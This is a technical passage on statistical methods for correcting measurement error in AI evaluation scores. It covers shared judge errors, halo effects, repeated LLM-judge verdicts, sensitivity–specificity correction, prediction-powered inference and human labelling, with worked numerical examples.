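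A shared error can also enter the predictor and the outcome with opposite signs. Suppose the evaluator subtracts each chat score from the agent score, to see which requests get worse in agent form, and regresses this gap on the chat score. In the original case, without the shared wording error, the true slope of the gap is 0.60 − 1 = −0.40. The naive slope is 0.40 − 1 = −0.60, because the chat noise enters the gap with a minus sign. Dividing the naive slope by 0.667 gives −0.90, which is further from the true slope. The evaluator should correct the slope of the agent score first and then subtract 1. Statisticians call this problem *coupled error*, and *Regression with covariates and outcome* (1999) presents two general methods for more complicated cases.

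Li and Ni use simulated paths to demonstrate the problem, estimating how strongly each step tends to continue in the direction of the last. Noise in one recorded position shifts the steps before and after it in opposite directions. When they correlated consecutive steps within one recording, the estimates were off by 0.44 on average and missed the true value in all 27 settings. When they instead correlated each step in one recording with the next step in a second, independent recording, and corrected the result for noise, the average error fell to 0.0007.

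### One transcript and one judge

Some safety tools are built in a way that lets their scores share errors. Petri, Anthropic's tool for automated audits, has one model probe another in conversation. According to the documentation of Petri's *Scorer*, a judge rates the transcript from 1 to 10 on 36 dimensions, such as deception, self-preservation and awareness of being audited. *Improving audit realism with inference time compute* notes that the rating for concerning behaviour is holistic and draws on the other ratings. A mistake in one rating can therefore pass directly into another.

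Suppose a researcher uses these ratings to test whether the scenarios that make a model suspicious also make it behave better. Both ratings come from the same sampled conversation, so an unusual conversation affects both. If the question is instead whether suspicion and good behaviour occur together within a conversation, the researcher needs both ratings from the same one. Differences between conversations are then part of the signal, and only the judge's errors are a problem.

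A judge's general impression of a response can affect every rating it gives that response, which psychologists call a *halo effect*. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models mark Brazilian school essays on five competencies and measured how strongly the marks for one essay were still correlated after a statistical model accounted for its quality. For the six cheapest judges, the median correlation was 0.31 when one call produced all five marks and 0.16 when each mark had its own call. Separate calls probably don't remove the halo entirely, because the judge still reads the same essay each time.

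It is unclear whether models show a larger halo than people do. Sunkavalli's planned comparison suggested that they might, but a later check on the same essays and scales found no sign of it. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), two judges distinguished four qualities of a summary about as sharply as experts did. The size of the halo seems to depend on the judge and the task, so an evaluator should measure it rather than use a figure from another study.

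### Two scores from one training run

When Li and Ni's two scores for how hard an image is to learn came from the same training run, their errors correlated at +0.28. For correlations, the formula corresponding to the one for slopes is

corrected correlation = true correlation + r × √((1 − R₁)(1 − R₂) / (R₁R₂))

where r is the correlation between the errors and R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities. In a simulation with a true correlation of 0.7, Li and Ni averaged two runs whose scores each had a reliability of 0.5. The averages have a reliability of 2/3, so the square root is 0.5, and an error correlation of 0.3 should add 0.15. The simulation gave the same figure, and an error correlation of 0.6 added 0.29. Doubling the number of runs halved the inflation.

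For the real scores, Li and Ni avoided this inflation by taking each score from a different run and both reliabilities from two further runs. Their test-then-correct rule then raised the observed correlation from 0.64 to 0.88, whereas the corrected value was 0.94 when both scores came from the same runs. The formula predicts a gap of about 0.05, close to the observed 0.06, but the match may be partly luck because the corrected value also depends on which runs are used for each score and for the reliabilities.

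Using separate runs makes the errors of the two scores independent, but the figure of 0.88 still depends on each score's noise averaging to zero for every image and on the runs being interchangeable. The value itself doesn't require normally distributed noise. Nobody knows the true correlation for these images, so the result can't be checked directly.

### When the scorer knows the outcome

Medical researchers worry that newly diagnosed patients remember their past diet differently from healthy people. Keogh and White call this *differential error*, meaning that the error in the predictor depends on the outcome. The equivalent in an evaluation is a judge that scores the chat response after seeing what the agent did.

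Suppose such a judge moves each chat score by 0.2 points for every point the agent score differs from the average. If the agent scores have a variance of 4 and no true relationship with chat harm, the covariance is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. The variance of the chat scores rises from 6 to 6.16, so the naive slope is 0.8/6.16 = 0.13. Subtracting the noise variance of 2 gives a corrected slope of 0.8/4.16 = 0.19.

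Fresh draws don't help here, because the judge applies the same knowledge to each one. Keogh and White warn that regression calibration assumes nondifferential error, and describe two alternatives. *Multiple imputation* fills in plausible target values using a model that includes the outcome. *Moment reconstruction* adjusts the scores so that their variance and their relationship with the outcome match those of the target values. With replicates alone, these methods can handle noise that is larger for some outcomes than for others, but they can't detect a shift the judge makes every time. Scoring the chat responses without showing the judge any agent results is much easier.

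An evaluator can also introduce differential error by hand-checking chat scores only for requests on which the agent did harm. The checks should cover a random sample of requests instead.

### Estimating the shared error from repeats

Sometimes the scores already exist and the evaluator can't separate their errors. Shaw, He and Shepherd (2018), in *Regression calibration to correct correlated errors in outcome and exposure*, extend regression calibration to this case. The evaluator needs a random subset of items with a second measurement of both the predictor and the outcome. The two errors may be correlated within a measurement, but neither may be correlated with the errors in the other measurement. Then

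cov(u, e) = ½ cov(agent score 1 − agent score 2, chat score 1 − chat score 2)

because the true values cancel in both differences. The evaluator uses this estimate to predict the error in each agent score from the chat score, subtracts it, and then carries out ordinary regression calibration. In the invented case, the predicted error is 0.6/6 = 0.10 per point of chat score. Subtracting it lowers the naive slope from 0.50 to 0.40, and dividing by 0.667 gives 0.60.

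The second measurement must use a new wording for both the chat and the agent version. If it reused the old wording, the wording error would also cancel in the differences, and the estimate of the shared error would be zero.

Shaw and colleagues simulated studies of 400 people in which the two errors correlated at 0.5 and each had as much variance as the true predictor. The table gives the mean squared error of the slope.

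| People measured twice | True slope of 1 | True slope of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None (uncorrected) | 0.10 | 5.12 |
| 25 | 0.62 | 52.64 |
| 50 | 0.20 | 1.33 |
| 100 | 0.17 | 0.56 |
| 400 | 0.11 | 0.19 |

With a true slope of 1, the shared error offset half of the attenuation, so the uncorrected slope was fairly accurate. Still, its 95% intervals contained the true slope only 70% of the time, compared with about 94% for the corrected slope with 400 repeats. With a true slope of 5, the correction greatly improved the estimate, except with 25 repeats, when it made the estimate far worse.

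Shaw and colleagues also give a real example in which both variables come from one questionnaire, much as two safety scores might come from one transcript. In questionnaire data from 29,294 women, a diet 1% richer in protein was associated with 0.14% fewer calories, a highly significant result. When they corrected this estimate using objective tests of protein and energy intake in 544 of the women, it rose to 0.31% but was no longer significant (p = 0.43). An analysis of the tested women alone gave 0.34% with less uncertainty (p = 0.07), so the questionnaires added very little.

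Repeated samples alone can't remove differential error. Removing it requires a subset of the data with either the true values or a second measurement whose errors are independent of everything else.

### Choosing items by their noisy scores

An evaluator who selects the worst requests by their scores and then reports those same scores also uses one error twice, because the noise that helped a request get selected is still in its reported score. In the invented example, a request that scores 3 points above average should score about 2.5 points above average on new samples with the same wording and 2.0 points above on new wordings.

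If the scores are normally distributed, the 20 worst of the 200 requests average about 4.3 points above the mean. On fresh draws they would average 3.6 points above it, and on new wordings 2.9. A developer who trained the model on these 20 requests and tested it again with new wordings would see their average fall by 1.4 points even if the training had done nothing. To measure the effect of training, the developer needs to score the chosen requests again before training and leave out the scores used to choose them.

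Leaderboards have the same problem, because the top model ranks first partly through luck. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, used half of each benchmark's tasks to rank models and the other half to score them again. The first-place score was off by 2.38 percentage points on average. They reduced this to 0.73 points by repeatedly ranking the models on random samples of the tasks and correcting for how much each sample inflated its winner's score. On SWE-bench Verified, they estimate that the leading score of 79.2% is 0.9 points too high, which is more than the 0.8 points by which new leaders in 2025 typically raised the record.

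Grouping items by a noisy score can also create false patterns. When Sunkavalli grouped Brazilian essays by their human marks, the judges marked the weakest fifth 62 points higher than the human markers did, on a scale of 1,000, and the strongest fifth 216 points lower. Some essays were in the weakest fifth because their human marker was harsh, and that harshness also widened the gap with the judge, so the pattern doesn't establish that the judges avoid the ends of the scale. Sunkavalli therefore used four sets of English essays with two human marks each, grouped the essays by the first mark and compared the judges' marks with the second. The pattern held in two sets, disappeared in one and reversed in the other.

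### Keeping the errors apart

The first remedy is to compute the two scores from separate draws, so that no output contributes to both. This removes shared sampling noise and requires no extra outputs when the chat and agent scores already come from different runs.

The second is to use separate judges. For the second version of Petri, Anthropic had three models from different companies judge each transcript independently, so a researcher could take one rating from each of two judges. If only one judge is available, separate calls for each rating are next best. For this reason, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses separate calls for its main results.

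Different judges still make some of the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority answer of 100 human annotators. The errors of two judges correlated at 0.39 on average, and the nine judges together were equivalent to only 2.18 independent ones. If one judge's error affects both the predictor and the outcome equally, using a second judge for one of them would remove about 60% of the covariance that error creates, assuming the average correlation of 0.39. The correlation ranged from 0.16 to 0.60 across pairs, so choosing a pair with a low correlation matters more than adding judges.

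*A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026) suggests that judges with the same base model, prompt template or tuning history are probably poor choices. It also helps to avoid judges related to the model under test. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overrated less accurate models, especially those from their own family, because they accepted wrong answers they would also have given.

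The third remedy is to calculate covariances only between different replicates, as in the instrumental-variable estimate, and to give each replicate its own wording:

slope = cov(agent score at one wording, chat score at another) / cov(chat scores at two different wordings)

Neither covariance contains a shared wording error, so the invented case gives 2.4/4 = 0.60. The smallest version needs three calls per request, two in chat and one as an agent, all with different wordings. An evaluator with more replicates can average over all the pairs. The evaluator should still test the reliability first. In Li and Ni's simulations with low reliability and at most 50 items, a correlation estimator of this kind was undefined or gave an impossible value in 48 to 68% of runs.

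## Correcting a judge's repeated mistakes with human labels

Using a separate judge for each of two scores keeps one judge's errors from affecting both, but each score still contains its own judge's errors. Repeated sampling does not expose a mistake that the judge makes every time. *SARSteer* (2025), which tests a defence for models that take spoken input, compared 500 judge verdicts with human labels and found 43 safe responses that the judge had labelled unsafe and only 3 unsafe responses that it had labelled safe. The paper attributes the false alarms to surface cues about the topic, which would still be there on a second reading.

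Repeated verdicts can therefore have a high ICC whether the judge is accurate or keeps making the same mistakes. Suppose a judge reads each of 100 responses ten times, and 50 of the responses are harmful. A perfect judge flags the 50 harmful responses every time and never flags the others. A second judge always flags the 50 responses that mention weapons and never flags the others, but only 25 of the responses it flags are harmful. Both judges have an ICC of 1, but the second is right about only half of the 100 responses, no better than chance. To tell which judge is accurate, an evaluator needs to know which responses are actually harmful.

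### What ten verdicts are worth

In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025, revised 2026), Zhang and Martinez measured how much of a judge's error repeats. They asked seven open models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, whether each of 250 human-labeled responses to reasoning questions was correct. Of these responses, 150 come from VerifyBench, where half the responses are correct, and 100 from VerifyBench-Hard, where fewer are. Each model judged each response ten times at temperature 0.7 under each of three prompts, for 52,500 verdicts. One prompt was the benchmark's own, one also asked for a difficulty rating, and one left out the reference answer.

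Zhang and Martinez calculated the ICC separately for correct and incorrect responses. When the truth is yes or no, two incorrect responses have the same target value, so if a judge consistently accepts one and rejects the other, the difference is error. A high ICC within a label therefore indicates consistent error, even though a high ICC across all items can be desirable.

On VerifyBench, the ICC within a label ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. If ρ is this ICC, N verdicts carry as much information as

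N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Ten verdicts were therefore worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent verdicts. Under the benchmark's own prompt, the judge whose errors repeated least had an ICC of 0.503. Twenty of its verdicts would be worth 1.89 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be worth only 1.99. Across both sets of responses, treating the ten verdicts as independent would typically make the standard error 2.7 times too small.

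The judges' own difficulty ratings did not help much. Conditioning on them removed at most 35% of the excess variance, partly because the judges rated almost every response as easy.

### Estimating a judge's errors without labels

A *latent class model* is meant to estimate a judge's error rates from repeated verdicts alone. It treats the true label as unknown and uses the number of favourable verdicts each response receives out of ten. If the verdicts were independent, these counts would form two clusters. A judge that accepts 20% of incorrect responses and 90% of correct ones would produce one cluster around 2 and another around 9. The clusters' positions would give the error rates, and their sizes would give the share of correct responses.

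This method fails when the judge repeats its errors. An incorrect response that the judge always accepts gets a count of 10, just like a correct response that it always accepts. A model that assumes independence treats responses with a count of 10 as correct and those with a count of 0 as incorrect, so it estimates very low error rates for the judge. Zhang and Martinez fitted such a model in 42 settings (seven judges, three prompts and two sets of responses). None of its 95% intervals for the false acceptance rate, the share of incorrect responses that the judge accepts, contained the value from human labels. The model also underestimated the sum of the two error rates in all 42 settings, by a median of 0.31.

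Their alternative gives each response its own acceptance probability, drawn from a Beta distribution. If π is the share of correct responses, a the false acceptance rate and r the false rejection rate, the probability of k acceptances in N verdicts is

(1 − π) × BetaBin(k; N, a, ρ) + π × BetaBin(k; N, 1 − r, ρ)

BetaBin is the beta-binomial distribution, with an average acceptance rate of a for incorrect responses and 1 − r for correct ones. A larger ρ spreads the counts towards 0 and N without changing those averages. When ρ = 0, the verdicts are independent.

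This model has four unknowns: π, a, r and ρ. With N verdicts per response, the counts run from 0 to N, and their probabilities must add up to 1, so the data provide N separate facts. Three verdicts are too few. Four provide as many facts as unknowns, but the equations can have two solutions. For example, Zhang and Martinez show that these two situations produce exactly the same distribution of counts from four verdicts:

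| | Share correct (π) | False acceptance (a) | False rejection (r) | ICC within a label (ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Second | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.71 |

A fifth verdict separates them, and Zhang and Martinez prove that five are enough for almost all values of the unknowns.

On VerifyBench, the beta-binomial intervals contained the true false acceptance rate in 19 of 21 settings. But their average width was 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.04 for the model that assumes independence. An interval that wide, such as 0.05 to 0.58, gives little information about the judge even if it contains the true rate.

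The model works worst when the judge can hardly tell correct responses from incorrect ones. The *acceptance gap* measures this ability as the acceptance rate for correct responses minus the rate for incorrect ones. It equals sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, also called Youden's J. The model must assume that the gap is positive, because the counts alone don't show which cluster contains the correct responses. In seven settings on VerifyBench-Hard, all without the reference answer, the gap was zero or negative. The model's intervals missed both error rates in all seven, and the model ranked incorrect responses above correct ones more often than not.

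The model also works poorly when a judge is very consistent. If every response gets either zero or ten acceptances, the ten verdicts contain no more information than one, and the model cannot tell the judge's errors from its correct verdicts. In simulations with a total error rate of 0.25 and ten verdicts per response, the model underestimated that rate by an average of 0.10 at an ICC of 0.75 and 0.19 at an ICC of 0.90. Using twenty verdicts made almost no difference. With VerifyBench's own prompt, six of the seven real judges had an ICC above 0.7 on that benchmark, so this weakness probably matters in practice.

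### What labelling a tenth of the responses adds

Zhang and Martinez then revealed the human labels for 10% of the responses in each setting (10 to 15 responses). Where the acceptance gap was positive, the average error in the estimated share of correct responses fell from 12.2 percentage points to 2.7. Where it was zero or negative, the error fell from 27.3 points to 4.0. These figures overstate the benefit, because the researchers chose the labelled responses so that the share of correct ones nearly matched the share in the whole sample. In a random sample of 10 to 15 responses, that share would often be further off.

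The labels didn't help classify the remaining responses. Where the gap was positive, the model ranked a randomly chosen correct response above a randomly chosen incorrect one 81% of the time without labels and 75% with them. The version with labels no longer assumes that the gap is positive, and with so few labels it sometimes got the direction wrong. Even knowing the judge's error rates exactly wouldn't show which of two responses, each accepted ten times, was wrongly accepted.

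A few human labels can therefore help a lot in estimating the rate of harmful responses, but picking out the worst responses requires a better judge or people to read those responses.

### Correcting a rate for sensitivity and specificity

If the evaluator wants only a rate and has some human labels, there is no need for repeated verdicts or a latent class model. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), apply a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. For a safety judge, *sensitivity* is the share of harmful responses that it flags, and *specificity* is the share of harmless responses that it leaves alone. The observed rate of flags mixes correct flags with false alarms:

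observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and flags 40% of responses. The corrected rate is (0.40 + 0.70 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.10/0.60 = 0.167. Out of 1,000 responses, about 167 are harmful, and the judge flags 150 of them. It also flags 250 of the 833 harmless ones, for a total of 400. This judge would flag 30% of responses from a model that never produced a harmful one. It overstates the true rate when that rate is below 75% and understates it when the rate is above 75%.

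The evaluator estimates sensitivity and specificity from responses with human labels, and the errors in those estimates carry over to the corrected rate. If m₁ harmful and m₀ harmless responses have labels, and the judge has read n others, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − π)² c(1 − c)/m₀ + π² s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s + c − 1)²

where p is the observed rate, π is now the true rate of harmful responses, s is sensitivity and c is specificity. With 1,000 verdicts and 100 labels of each kind, the standard error in the example is 0.07, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.30. Nearly all of the uncertainty from the labels comes from the specificity, because most responses are harmless. Lee and colleagues therefore suggest using a small pilot to decide how to divide the labels. Their rule would put about 144 of the 200 labels on harmless responses, which lowers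 the standard error to 0.06.

If the same 200 labels had gone to a random sample of the responses, with no judge, the standard error of the rate would have been only 0.026. Lee and colleagues show that, for a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity, both must exceed about 0.85 before the corrected rate can beat human labels alone, even with unlimited verdicts from the judge. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

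Dividing by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 creates the same danger as dividing a slope by a low reliability. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how this can reverse a comparison between two models. Fiedler had Mistral Large judge answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. Gemma was truly ahead by 4.8 percentage points, but the judge was much worse at marking Gemma's answers, with an acceptance gap of 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen.

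| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with one shared set of labels | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate labels for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |

The judge's error rates, estimated from labels on one model's answers, were wrong for the other model's answers, and the division in the correction enlarged the mistake. Labeling each model's answers separately removed the false certainty but left an interval too wide to use. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found the same weakness in safety judges. It compared several judges with human labels and found that their accuracy depended on the model under test and the category of harm. Even when all the judges agreed, they could still be wrong. An evaluator who compares models should therefore have humans label some responses from each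 one.

### Correcting the average with prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) needs no estimate of sensitivity or specificity. The evaluator takes the judge's average over all the unlabelled responses and subtracts the judge's average error on a labelled random sample:

estimated rate = judge's average − average of (judge's verdict − human label)

The judge might flag 40% of all the responses as harmful. If it also flags 40% of the labelled sample, where people find 16.7% harmful, its average error is 23.3 percentage points and the corrected estimate is 40% − 23.3% = 16.7%. Subtracting the average error also works for graded scores. The labelled responses must be a random sample of those under study, but the method requires no assumptions about how the judge makes mistakes.

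Poor judges have noisy errors, and subtracting them can add more noise than the judge's verdicts remove. A tuned version, called PPI++, therefore starts from the human average and gives the judge a weight w:

estimated rate = human average on labelled sample + w × (judge's average on the unlabelled responses − judge's average on the labelled sample)

A weight of 1 gives ordinary PPI, and a weight of 0 gives an estimate based only on the human labels. For yes-or-no labels, the best weight is the slope from regressing the human label on the judge's verdict, reduced slightly because the unlabelled set is finite. In the example, 37.5% of flagged responses and 2.8% of the others are truly harmful, so the slope is 0.35. With 1,000 unlabelled responses and 200 labelled ones, the best weight is 0.29.

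In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (ICML), Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved that in large samples PPI never has a higher variance than the sensitivity–specificity correction, if the labelled sample is random and the judge is better than chance. If the labelled responses in the example are now a random sample, their variance formulas give the following standard errors.

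| Method | Standard error of the rate |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity–specificity correction | 0.057 |
| PPI | 0.036 |
| 200 human labels alone | 0.026 |
| Tuned PPI | 0.024 |

With tuned PPI, the judge's 1,000 verdicts are worth about 42 extra human labels. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both 0.95, the verdicts would be worth about 280.

Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on human votes from Chatbot Arena. They compared Claude Opus 4 with three other models, used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges, and treated a random 10% of the votes as the labelled sample. With the sensitivity–specificity correction, the 90% intervals for Claude's win rate had an average width of 0.76 to 0.96, which leaves most win rates possible. The average width was 0.35 to 0.44 with PPI and 0.27 to 0.30 with tuned PPI. But the 41 to 49 human votes in each labelled sample would alone have given an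 interval no wider than about 0.26, so these judges seem to have added no precision.

The conference site's summary of *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* describes the PPI approach as "often, though not always" more reliable for the same number of labels. Lee and colleagues describe a case where it fails. Suppose the evaluator chooses 100 harmful and 100 harmless responses to label. The judge flags 60% of them and people call 50% harmful, so the judge's average error is 0.10. PPI gives 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30, which is far too high. The sensitivity–specificity correction still gives 0.167, because it measures the judge's errors separately for harmful and harmless responses.

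Which method to use depends mainly on where the labels come from. Tuned PPI is better when they are a fresh random sample, while the sensitivity–specificity correction is safer when they are old or deliberately balanced, provided the judge's error rates are the same on the new responses. If those rates depend on something the evaluator can observe, such as response length, Lee and colleagues suggest correcting short and long responses separately and then combining the results.

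Zhang and Martinez compared PPI with their own model in a simulation of 500 responses, 50 of which were randomly chosen and labelled. With an acceptance gap of 0.75, the typical error in the estimated rate was 0.037 for their model, 0.048 for PPI and 0.068 for the labels alone. With a poor judge, whose gap was 0.20, the errors were 0.064, 0.089 and 0.065 respectively. The simulated data followed their model exactly, which favours it, but their model still barely improved on the labels alone when the judge was poor.

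### Correcting a slope with human labels

Human labels can also correct a slope. Keogh and White say the ideal source of information about measurement error is a sample in which the true value is observed, and they treat repeated measurements as the substitute when no such sample is feasible. The evaluator has people score a random subset of items and regresses the human score on the judge's score. The human score replaces the second replicate used earlier in regression calibration. The resulting λ accounts for the judge's repeated mistakes because the human score does not contain them.

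Correction with human labels also works when the judge compresses the scale. In the earlier example of such a judge, with three wordings per request, dividing the uncorrected slope of 0.56 by the reliability from replicates, 0.75, gave a corrected slope of 0.75, although the true slope was 0.60. Regressing human scores on the judge's scores would give a λ of 0.94, and 0.56/0.94 is 0.60.

For yes-or-no verdicts, λ is the slope from the PPI example, 0.35. If agent scores are 3 points higher when a chat response is truly harmful, they will be only about 1 point higher when the judge flags the response. Dividing that smaller difference by 0.35 recovers the 3 points, as long as the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the agent scores.

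The result depends heavily on which responses people score. In one version of the invented case, the judge's reading of particular requests contributes a variance of 1. If the target is the average score people would give, the variance of 6 in the three-draw chat means consists of 3 from the target values and 1 each from the judge, the wording and the sampling. The slope to recover is 0.80.

| What people score for each request in the subset | Covariance with the judge's score | λ | Corrected slope |
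|---|---|---|---|
| The same three responses | 5 | 5/6 | 0.48 |
| Three new responses at a new wording | 3 | 3/6 | 0.80 |

If people score the same responses that the judge scored, their scores contain the same wording and sampling errors as the judge's, and the regression counts those errors as signal. The resulting slope, 0.48, is correct for how harmful those particular responses were. It matches the earlier slope from three draws at one wording only by coincidence, since that estimate left in a different set of errors.

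New responses to a new wording share nothing with the old score except the target value, so the regression gives the right λ. The human scores are noisier measures of the target in this design, but they are the outcome of the regression, so the added noise only makes λ less precise. With 50 requests in the subset, λ has a standard error of at least 0.11, and the corrected slope could be from about 0.6 to 1.4. With all 200 requests, the range would be about 0.7 to 1.0.

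A simple random subset is usually good enough. *Sampling Strategies for Internal Validation Samples for Exposure Measurement–Error Correction* used waist circumference as a stand-in for direct measures of abdominal fat and found little benefit in choosing the subset by strata or from the extremes. It also recommends considering an analysis of the subset alone. If people have scored 100 of the 200 requests, regressing the agent scores on those human scores may be nearly as precise as correcting the judge, and the judge's errors don't affect the result.

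### Errors in the human labels

All these methods treat the human label as correct. Zhang and Martinez found that some of the responses their judges disagreed on most had published labels that were hard to defend. Lee and colleagues note that when people systematically disagree, the target may have to be a distribution of human judgements instead of a single label.

Random human error has little effect on a graded score in the regression for λ, but it biases yes-or-no labels. Suppose people mislabel 5% of responses at random in the example where 16.7% are harmful. Harmless responses are more common, so more labels change from harmless to harmful than the other way round, and the human labels give a rate of 20%. The judge's sensitivity appears to be 0.78 instead of 0.90, because some of the responses it seems to miss are harmless. The corrected rate is also 20%. PPI gives the same answer,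 since both methods estimate the rate people would have reported if they had labelled every response.

Having two people label some of the responses independently shows how often they disagree, though not which mistakes they share. Hiding the judge's verdict from them, as *SARSteer* did, helps keep them from repeating the judge's mistakes.

Adding judges is cheaper than collecting human labels and can expose one judge's peculiarities, such as those behind much of the variance in AILuminate scores. But mistakes that all the judges make go undetected. Kohli tested nine judges on 1,000 questions, and all nine were wrong on the same 51. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When all nine gave the same answer, it differed from the majority answer of 100 human annotators 9% of the time.

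The table matches each kind of error to the data that can reveal it.

| Kind of error | Data that can reveal it | What those data still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random variation between responses | More draws of each item at the same wording | Errors from the wording and the judge's consistent mistakes |
| Effect of a wording on particular items | More wordings of each item | Errors that persist across wordings, such as signs of a test |
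| One judge's own reading of particular items | More judges, preferably from different model families | Mistakes that the judges share |
| Mistakes that all the judges share, or a compressed scale | Human labels on a random sample | Errors from the wording, if people score the existing responses, and mistakes that people share |
| Error common to the predictor and the outcome | Separate runs for the two scores, with different wordings and judges | Errors that carry over between runs, such as mistakes that both judges make |
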